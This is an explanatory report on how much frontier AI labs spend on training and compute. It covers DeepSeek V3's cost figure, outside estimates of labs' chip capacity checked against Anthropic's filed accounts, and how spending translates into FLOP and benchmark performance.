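DeepSeek's total spending was much larger than the $6 million headline figure for V3. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that it had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, with servers costing $1.6 billion and another $944 million in operating costs. V3's final run used about 4% of those chips for under two months. Patel and colleagues compared the headline figure to quoting one part from a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. Their totals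 are far too high to be the cost of V3, though, because the chips were also used to serve customers, train other models and run the hedge fund's trading.

A fair comparison sets the cost of V3's final run against the cost of another model's final run. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". By that estimate V3 was several times cheaper, and Amodei thought ordinary progress in methods could account for the difference. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and he did not give an exact figure for Claude. Even so, this comparison is much better than the popular one he was answering. The claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions compares one lab's final run with other labs' entire budgets.

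Other readers applied the figure to the wrong model. SiliconANGLE's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese startup DeepSeek stuns AI world* (2025) gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further to reason through problems. DeepSeek published R1's own figure, $294,000, that September. CTV News reported this as the cost of training R1 and mentioned Altman's $100 million two sentences later. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for V3.

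*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own models, still includes the V3 figure of $5.576 million in a table of model costs. A ministry that based its budget on that table could pay for the final training run but not for the work leading up to it.

### Did the figure bring down Nvidia's shares?

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. Kahn (2025), reporting that day, attributed the fall to DeepSeek's models, which seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the training cost and so suggested that labs could buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

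The pattern of losses fits this explanation. Taboga found that an index of chip companies fell 9.1% between 24 and 27 January, while Meta and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, rose slightly. Taboga compares this with July 2026, when another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. That model was also close to the best available, but Moonshot AI priced it as a frontier product, at roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not claim that training had been unusually cheap. American shares fell 1.5% overall in both episodes, but the second time Nvidia lost only 4.6%, and the heaviest losses were at competing Chinese labs, including 35.1% at Z.ai. Taboga does not treat the comparison as proof of cause, because company earnings and other news were also moving prices both times.

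The timing of the fall is harder to explain. DeepSeek had published its $5.576 million figure a month earlier. Understanding AI found it odd that investors would wait a week after R1's release to react, and suggested that traders had heard about President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan. Trump announced the plan later on the day of the fall, and chip shares did not fall again. The author admits having no proof. The delay could also have a simpler cause, since DeepSeek's app only overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app over the weekend before the fall.

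Another possible cause of the fall in Nvidia's stock is a 12,000-word post published on 24 January, in which the blogger Jeffrey Emanuel argued for betting against the company. Well-known investors shared the post with millions of followers, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*. But DeepSeek was one of Emanuel's reasons, so the post may just have spread the news about DeepSeek.

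The effect of V3's training cost is hardest to separate from that of R1's price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Investors learned about V3's low training cost and R1's low price at about the same time, and either could have made them doubt the industry's spending plans. The training cost figure probably contributed to the fall, but no one has measured how much.

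PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* notes that Bank of America was already calling DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure "misleading" on 28 January because it left out research and experiments. Opponents of disclosure can cite the episode, although DeepSeek had stated that exclusion openly. DeepSeek had also described the figure as its "total training costs", which probably added to the confusion.

### Seven principles for counting

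DeepSeek wanted to show how efficient it was, so it had a reason to count narrowly. Laws can create the same incentive if they place extra duties on models above a certain training cost or amount of compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, proposes seven principles for counting under such laws:

1. Count all the cost and compute that went into the final system.
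2. Leave out the cost of producing open resources that the lab obtained for free.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Separate thresholds for cost and compute make sense because a lab can trade one for the other. It can pay people to write training data, which costs a lot of money but uses no compute, or generate the data with a model, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. Updating the rules regularly also makes sense, but labs would need to restate their old figures after each change so that readers could compare one year with the next.

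Counting everything mainly guards against what the three authors call the distillation loophole. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose Harbor spends $400 million on a large model that it never releases, then $20 million on the final run of a small one that learns from it. The small model depended on $420 million of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a method that would let Harbor report only the $20 million. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would count the large model too.

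The paper's example is V3, which DeepSeek improved using a model from the R1 series. The loophole may have made little difference to V3's figure. If the extra training behind the R1-series model cost about as much as R1's, including it would raise the figure by only 5%. The experiments, which the figure also leaves out, probably cost far more.

Harbor would also need a rule for dividing shared costs. If it trained ten small models from the same large one and charged the full $400 million to each, their reported costs would add up to $4.2 billion, although Harbor had spent only $600 million. A regulator assessing one model at a time might accept that, but an economist adding up the industry's spending could not, because the same $400 million would be counted ten times.

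Leaving out free resources is correct for measuring how much a lab spent. It is less helpful for measuring how much computing produced a model's abilities, because a lab that started with V3's free weights would report none of the computing used to train them. Casper and colleagues accept this partly because the records for open models are often poor. They would still consider counting anything the lab itself had released in roughly the previous six months, because otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free.

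The exclusion for safety work is the hardest to defend. Its purpose is reasonable, because if safety work counted towards a threshold, a lab just below the threshold would have a reason to do less of it. Some cases are clear, such as removing child abuse images from training data. But training a model to refuse criminal requests can also make it easier to sell to businesses, and a lab may do it in the same run that teaches the model to follow instructions. Casper and colleagues recognise that labs could pass off other work as safety work, and want labs to justify each exclusion in a form that auditors can check. However, the auditor would have to know how the work affected the model's abilities, which the lab itself may not know.

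The exclusion also achieves little in most cases. If safety work takes 2% of a model's compute, counting it matters only when the model is within about 2% of the threshold. But a lab that relabeled a fifth of its training as safety work could bring a model that was well above the threshold below it. Readers would also no longer see how much labs spend on safety. It would be better to include safety work in the total and show it on a separate line, so that a regulator could subtract it if the law required.

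### What a cost statement would need

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) contains a good cost statement for a very small project, in which people and AI agents worked on computer models of cells. The project cost $7,703, including $4,040 for 2,020 chip-hours at an assumed $2 each and $3,339 for the use of two DeepSeek models. An appendix gives the source of each number and notes what is missing. For example, some early training jobs left no central log, and an alternative estimate for the whole period gives 6% more chip-hours. Because the hours and the assumed price are listed separately, readers can recalculate the cost with a different price.

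A frontier lab would need more lines. DeepSeek's cost table for V3 supplied the first two and little else.

| Line in the statement | What DeepSeek gave for V3 |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours for the final run, by stage and type of chip | 2.788 million H800 hours in three stages |
| Price per chip-hour, and whether the lab actually paid it | $2, assumed |
| For owned hardware: purchase price, age and rate of depreciation | Not in the table |
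| Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models | Excluded, with no amount |
| Models that supplied training data, and how their cost is shared | Named in the report, but not priced |
| Data from outside suppliers and paid workers | Not in the table |
| Research staff, with and without pay in shares | Not in the table |
| Safety work, included in the total | Not shown separately |
| Free resources, estimates and known gaps | Exclusion of earlier research stated |

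The statement should also agree with the company's accounts. The research compute for all of a lab's models, plus an entry for research that belongs to no particular model, should add up to its research compute expense for the same period. MiniMax and Z.ai already publish an expense readers could use for this check. Anthropic would first have to separate research from serving customers in its $9.9 billion quarterly total.

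## How accurate are outside estimates of what labs spend?

Anthropic is the only large American lab that has published full accounts of its own, and it did so only in October 2026. For the other labs, and for Anthropic before then, outsiders have had to estimate spending from the electricity a lab's data centres draw, the chips manufacturers have sold, the accounts of the lab's business partners, and leaked documents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn this evidence into estimates, in enough detail for others to repeat the calculations.

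Most of these estimates measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and other chips count in proportion to their own maximum speed. Nvidia's newer GB200, for example, counts as 2.53 H100s. Converting between capacity and spending requires a price per chip-hour.

### From electricity or money to chips

OpenAI's computing power is relatively easy to estimate because the company published its power capacity, about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and networking and other equipment bring that to about 1,450. A megawatt therefore runs roughly 690 H100s. A megawatt of GB200s provides as much computing power as about 1,210 H100s, so the estimate depends heavily on which chips OpenAI has. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia had been selling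 shortly before. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

Part of that range comes from doubt about what OpenAI was measuring. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building systems, in which case the computing equipment draws less and the estimate is too high. The method also probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Including them could raise the estimate by as much as a quarter.

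For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI had no power figure and started from money instead:

chips = annual spending rate / (price per chip-hour × 8,760).

The Information had reported that Anthropic's cloud computing bills were $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to both totals and estimated that Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per chip-hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents. The 90% range is wide, from 145,000 to 298,000, because Epoch AI didn't know the price Anthropic paid or how quickly its spending rose within the year.

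Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's compute from both power and spending. For the end of 2025, the power-based estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the spending-based estimate is 1.64 million, a difference of 6%. For the end of 2024, the estimates are 384,000 and 506,000, a difference of about a third. An error of that size seems normal even for a lab that has disclosed useful information.

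### Partners' filings and leaks

A lab's suppliers may have to publish accounts even when the lab doesn't. SpaceX's filing, for instance, revealed how much Anthropic pays the company to rent chips. Filings can also put an upper limit on estimates of spending that nobody has reported. The cloud company CoreWeave had $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, with 45% from one customer, 20% from another and no more than 10% from anyone else. Epoch AI is almost certain that the top two were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore spent at most $200 million with CoreWeave that quarter, an annual rate of $800 million. Its contract averages $2.3 billion a year, so most of the capacity was evidently not running yet.

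The main weakness of this method is that suppliers report only what matters to their own investors, often months later. Cape Fear Advisors traced Anthropic's deals through its partners' filings but found one CoreWeave deal in none of them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the $50 billion infrastructure plan Anthropic announced in November 2025, but only from later disclosures. Evidence about one supplier also may not show what a lab pays the others. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* reports Anthropic's Amazon bills, but its author could not confirm whether Anthropic also shared revenue with Google.

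Leaked documents come closest to a lab's own accounts, but their numbers may be projections and often lack definitions. Some are a competitor's guesses. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 starts from the 1.4 gigawatts given in an OpenAI memo to investors. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Even accurate figures can be hard to compare, because labs account for sales through cloud companies differently. When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts all of the revenue and pays for the computing. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI follows each company's own practice, and reckons that the choice of method could change the compute estimates by 10% to 25%.

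### Labs inside large companies

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs don't publish their power use or spending, so Epoch AI starts with the revenue that chip suppliers report, estimates how many chips each parent company has bought, and subtracts those not yet installed. Installation probably takes between six weeks and six months. Problems with a new product can cause longer delays, as when overheating racks held up many GB200 systems in early 2025.

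For Google, the calculation for the end of 2025 runs as follows:

1. Google owned about 5.0 million H100-equivalents, most of them chips of its own design.
2. About 69% were running, or 3.4 million.
3. Half of the running chips served Google's cloud business, according to its finance chief.
4. DeepMind's models used perhaps 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall.
5. That comes to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

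The first step is fairly reliable, with a range of 4.3 million to 5.9 million, but the fourth is largely guesswork. Google's cloud business rents chips to outsiders such as Anthropic, but it also runs Gemini for corporate customers, and Google has not published the split. The non-cloud half covers DeepMind's research and consumer versions of Gemini as well as advertising, maps and translation. Epoch AI's resulting range for DeepMind is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

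Other evidence does little to narrow the estimates of DeepMind's spending on computing. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which include its general AI research. That is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, which suggests DeepMind's research is of similar size. But Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of the total went to computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind used about 40% of Google's computing capacity for training alone. Epoch AI found this hard to reconcile with the cloud business using half of the capacity, because that would leave only 10% for consumer Gemini, search and advertising.

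DeepMind's spending is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI suggests that an H100-equivalent costs Google less than $1 an hour. Even if the cost were exactly $1, the estimated range for the number of chips DeepMind uses implies annual costs of $9 billion to $22 billion.

Outsiders also struggle to tell how much of Meta's computing goes to its AI division, because the company's recommendation systems for posts and advertisements are themselves large AI models that run on the same kinds of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the division uses 33% to 80% of Meta's running chips, but calls the range "vibe-sy".

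### Who uses the world's AI compute?

The last column of this table divides the top of each range by the bottom.

| Lab, end of 2025 | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
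| xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 |

xAI has the narrowest range even though it belongs to SpaceX, a much larger company. Most of its chips sat in two data centres in Memphis, whose size SpaceX has described, and nobody else was renting them at the time. What makes a lab hard to estimate is shared hardware, more than ownership by a larger company. xAI itself became harder to estimate in 2026, once SpaceX began renting chips to Anthropic and Google.

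The table can't settle whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing, because their ranges overlap almost entirely.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares the labs' compute with the world total. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's share of running compute is 11% in the first case and 15% in the second, hence the estimate of 10% to 15%.

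The medians for the five labs add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million total. With the longer delay, their share would be close to half but probably still below it, because the delay would also shrink the estimates for Google and Meta. The rest of the world's AI compute runs smaller labs' models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else. Using total chip sales to measure frontier labs' resources would therefore overstate them by a factor of two or more.

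### Checking the estimates against Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filing allows a direct check on one of these reconstructions, Epoch AI's estimate of the company's 2025 spending from The Information's reports. The audited revenue below comes from Almazora (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, and the compute and infrastructure expense comes from Kanchwala, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Total expenses are revenue plus the operating loss of $8.06 billion, and staff and other costs are total expenses minus compute.

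| Anthropic, 2025 | Estimate | Filing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | 2% low |
| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% low |
| – Research compute | $4.1 billion | Not given | Unknown |
| – Inference compute | $2.7 billion | Not given | Unknown |
| Staff and other costs | $2.9 billion | $5.3 billion | 45% low |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.7 billion | 23% low |

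The outside figures for revenue and compute were close to the filed ones. Epoch AI had allowed for an error of about 20% in the reported compute bill, and the filed figure is well within that range. The filed figure may include some infrastructure that the press figure left out.

Epoch AI's estimate of total expenses was much further off, probably because of the loss figure it used. The Information had reported a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual writing-off of assets), and Epoch AI added this to revenue. Companies often exclude share-based pay from such figures too, as Anthropic does in its adjusted profits, and that may explain much of the $3 billion shortfall.

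The error made Anthropic appear more reliant on compute, relative to staff, than it is. Epoch AI put compute at 70% of expenses and staff and other costs at 30%, but the audited accounts show 58% and 42%.

Net loss would have been a poor test of outside estimates. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, eight times the loss Epoch AI used, but $34 billion of it was an accounting charge. The remaining $8 billion or so is close to the operating loss.

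These results are weaker evidence of outsiders' skill at estimating spending than they look. The Information's figures were Anthropic's own projections from late in the year, so a close match mainly shows that the projections were accurate and that reporters relayed them correctly. The research and inference figures add up to the reported compute bill of $6.8 billion, as expected, because all three came from the same outlet's reporting.

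A more independent check uses the chip count, which Epoch AI estimated from the power memo and the size of Amazon's data centres. According to Sacra, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $4.38 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.95 billion for the last three. Epoch AI cites long-term rents of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour in 2025. At those prices, $2.95 billion would pay for an average of 840,000 to 1.03 million H100-equivalents over the three months, which fits a growing fleet that reached 1.19 million by the end of December. The test is loose because the expense covers more than chip rental and Anthropic's actual prices are secret.

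The OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported compute bill for 2025 was 42% as large. Epoch AI suggested, as one explanation, that Anthropic had grown late in the year. The quarterly figures in the filing support this, since 40% of the year's expense fell in the last quarter, and steady growth would have put the share at about 35%. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap. Cheaper chips may account for some of the rest, or the memo may have been wrong.

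Before the filing, Augment had also collected reported revenue and profit figures for early 2026, and Epoch AI had cited a plan to spend about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Before the filing | Filing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to March | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | 1% high |
| Revenue, April to June | $10.9 billion (projected) | $11.6 billion | 6% low |
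| Operating profit, April to June | $559 million (projected) | $974 million | 43% low |
| Compute, January to June | About $9 billion (planned) | $8.945 billion | 1% high |

The profit projection missed by much more than the revenue projection because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. A revenue error of 6% was larger than the whole profit Anthropic expected. The compute plan was almost exactly right for the half-year, but it implied that spending would double from one quarter to the next, when it actually rose 64%. Forecasters who extrapolate from leaked quarterly figures should expect errors like this, even when the totals are accurate.

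Estimates of future commitments were the least accurate. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which relied on public documents, counted more than $180 billion. In early September, The Information put the total at $517 billion, as Parekh reported. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a draft leaked later that month gave $518 billion. These two figures are so close that they may share a source. Public documents had captured only about a third of the total in the leaked draft. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the total had passed $895 billion by 2 November, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Some of the increase came from new contracts, which no earlier count could have included.

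### What only a lab can supply

With help from leaks, outsiders estimated Anthropic's annual revenue and total compute spending to within 10%. Audited accounts still improved estimates of the long-run trend. Anthropic's compute spending grew 17-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to $7.33 billion in 2025, or about fourfold a year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* uses the filing to extend the series into 2026 and finds the same rate, compared with threefold a year for OpenAI.

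The filing does not show how Anthropic divides its compute between research and customers. The audited total was $0.5 billion higher than the estimate, so research took between 56% of compute in 2025, if the whole difference was inference, and 63%, if it was all research. That range holds only if the press figures behind the split were right, and the accounts contain nothing to check them against. Epoch AI also assumed that the whole cost of providing Anthropic's products was inference compute, which would overstate inference if that cost included anything else.

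Physical evidence also can't show how a lab divides its compute between experiments and serving customers, since the same chips can do both at different times. Epoch AI estimates how many chips were available to each lab, but not how many were idle.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such measures. Google would have to do something similar before outsiders could tell whether DeepMind has 1 million or 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

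## How much can spending reveal about the capability of AI models?

Even if Google revealed exactly how much it spends on computing for DeepMind, forecasters trying to infer Gemini's abilities would have to convert dollars into hours of chip time and the hours into FLOP, adjust for the efficiency of the lab's methods, and then predict the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Each step requires an assumption, and errors in those assumptions compound.

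### From dollars to FLOP

One formula covers the first two steps:

FLOP = dollars ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation.

The factor of 3,600 converts hours into seconds. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, which is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

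Harbor, the invented lab, spent $500 million on final training runs at $2 per chip-hour. If its chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and it achieves 40% utilisation, then

$500 million ÷ $2 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The simpler calculation for Harbor earlier gave 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which in effect assumes 28% utilisation. Outsiders rarely know which assumption is closer to the truth. When Denain and Wu used this formula in reverse to convert the FLOP of Chinese models into dollars, they allowed for prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15% to 35%. Harbor's money would buy 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the highest price and lowest utilisation, and 4.2 × 10²⁶ at the lowest price and highest utilisation.

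How much compute a lab gets for its money also depends on the type of training. Labs first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then improve it in a second stage called post-training. Post-training now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the successful ones. Generating those attempts uses chips inefficiently, so Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20% for reinforcement learning. A lab that moves money from pre-training to reinforcement learning will get fewer FLOP for it, even if its models improve faster.

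Even the peak speed of a single chip depends on how precisely it stores numbers. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. *Please Report Your Compute*, an article written soon after GPT-4's release, therefore asked developers to publish their total FLOP and the number format they used, rather than only their hardware and training time.

The estimate gets much worse if a lab publishes only its research budget. If another lab disclosed $5 billion of research compute, $500 million to $1.15 billion would go to final runs, based on the 10% to 23% shares found for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. That money would usually cover several models, and the split varies between labs. GPT-4.5 took almost four fifths of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs, while MiniMax's largest model took about 40% of MiniMax's.

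| What the analyst knows | Estimated FLOP | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million for final runs, plus price, speed and utilisation | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| $500 million for final runs | 0.9–4.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 |
| $5 billion research budget: all final runs | 0.9–9.7 × 10²⁶ | 11 |
| $5 billion research budget: largest model only | 0.36–7.7 × 10²⁶ | 21 |

These are outer limits, reached only if the errors in every assumption push the estimate the same way. If price and utilisation vary independently, the likely range in the second row is about threefold. But all the rows keep the chips' peak speed fixed, and an outsider may not know which chips the lab used.

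### From FLOP to effective compute

Forecasters calculate effective compute by adjusting FLOP for algorithmic efficiency, but published estimates differ on how quickly efficiency rises, partly because researchers measure it differently.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published model-building recipes and public collections of training text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

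*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It estimated that the compute needed to reach the same score fell by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, and by a factor of 11 on a set of hard mathematics problems.

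| Estimate | What it measures | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 44-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute to predict text as well as GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | 7.5-fold | About 3.4-fold |

Small differences between the yearly rates grow as they compound. Relative to a base two years earlier, Harbor's 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would count as 1.3 × 10²⁷ at the lowest rate and 4.2 × 10²⁷ at the highest, a threefold range. Combining this with the 21-fold range for a lab that publishes only its research budget gives a roughly 70-fold range for effective compute.

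A steady yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe progress. In the results from Mertens and colleagues, the whole 7.5-fold gain came in the first half of the period. The size of the gain also depends on which models they include. Applying their formula to their separate results for major developers gives a gain of about 51-fold among models with above-median compute, but only 1.7-fold among those below. Each group has just 61 models, and the 1.7-fold gain is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

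One reason for such differences is that some methods only bring large gains at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A forecaster who used the small-run result to predict the large run would miss most of the benefit. Patel and Han's experiment measures cause and effect more cleanly than a comparison of released models, but its scale is a serious limitation, because its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, 36 million times less than Harbor's.

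### From effective compute to test scores

Mertens and colleagues also estimated how closely training compute predicts performance. Their equation is

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(FLOP) + period + developer + remainder.

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for the fact that a model can't score above 100%. "Period" represents progress in methods that all developers share. "Developer" represents any lasting advantage of one company, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is any variation the other terms don't explain. According to this equation, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, but a score of 90% to only about 95%.

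Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and differences between developers explained 14%. Almost half remained unexplained. Among models from ten major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. The best model in the first part of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last part, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. According to the regression, extra compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3. These gains were partly offset by a loss of 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. Compute had the largest effect because, by this study's figures, the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while efficiency improved only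 7.5-fold.

That 5,000-fold figure is questionable because it relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the same model assumed at most 100,000 H100s running for 165 days, which could not have done more than 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations even at full 8-bit speed throughout. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the total would be about 5.6 × 10²⁶, or one seventh of the study's figure. With this lower number and the rest of the regression unchanged, compute would add about 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still most of the rise. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from this kind of estimate, and still found that scaling up compute was the main source of progress at the frontier.

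A bigger problem is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded them because the data didn't include the compute such models use while answering. When ten of them were added, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, although it was still the largest factor. Most leading models since late 2024 have been reasoning models, so the study covers a period when training compute was probably a better guide to capability than it is now.

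By the same regression, the 70-fold uncertainty in effective compute means that a model with a best-guess score of 50% could score anywhere from about a third to about two thirds. Publishing the exact FLOP would shrink this range a lot, but models would still differ in how efficiently their developers used compute. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. For a model expected to score 50%, that spread alone corresponds to scores from 35% to 65%.

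Spending is an even poorer guide to what cheap models can do. Among major developers, the least compute used to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. A regulator who watched only large budgets would miss much cheaper models gaining abilities that were once at the frontier.

### GPT-5 and Anthropic

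OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. Every earlier version of GPT had probably used more compute than the one before.

The explanation is post-training. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning techniques then let labs reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a lab could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by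 benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But this would have taken more experiments and more time, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Ranking the two models by the cost of their final training runs would have put them in the wrong order. But OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and some of that money paid for the experiments behind the new techniques. This is one reason to judge capability by a lab's total research budget rather than the cost of its latest model, even though the budget is harder to convert into FLOP.

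Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. By one estimate, labs could increase reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, labs could keep scaling post-training only by increasing their whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to check this prediction.

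The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that research budgets are also an unreliable guide to capability. In 2025 Anthropic spent about half as much as OpenAI on research compute, and at the end of the year it had about two thirds as much computing capacity, by outside estimates. Its models still went on to overtake OpenAI's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* tracks each lab's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and because it had been improving slightly faster to begin with, it caught up and took the lead.

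Anthropic does not seem to have outspent OpenAI in 2026 either. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months was less than 40% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute over the whole year. But the growth of a lab's budget may matter as well as its size. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes much of Anthropic's faster progress to a rapid increase in research compute. Spending could then help explain why Anthropic sped up, even though comparing the labs' spending would not have predicted which one would lead.

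### Trends, rankings and dates

Spending is most useful for forecasting the industry's trend, because constant errors cancel out. If an analyst assumes twice the true utilisation every year, every FLOP estimate is double the true figure, but the growth rate is still correct. Differences between labs also matter less, since an industry forecast doesn't depend on which company builds the best model.

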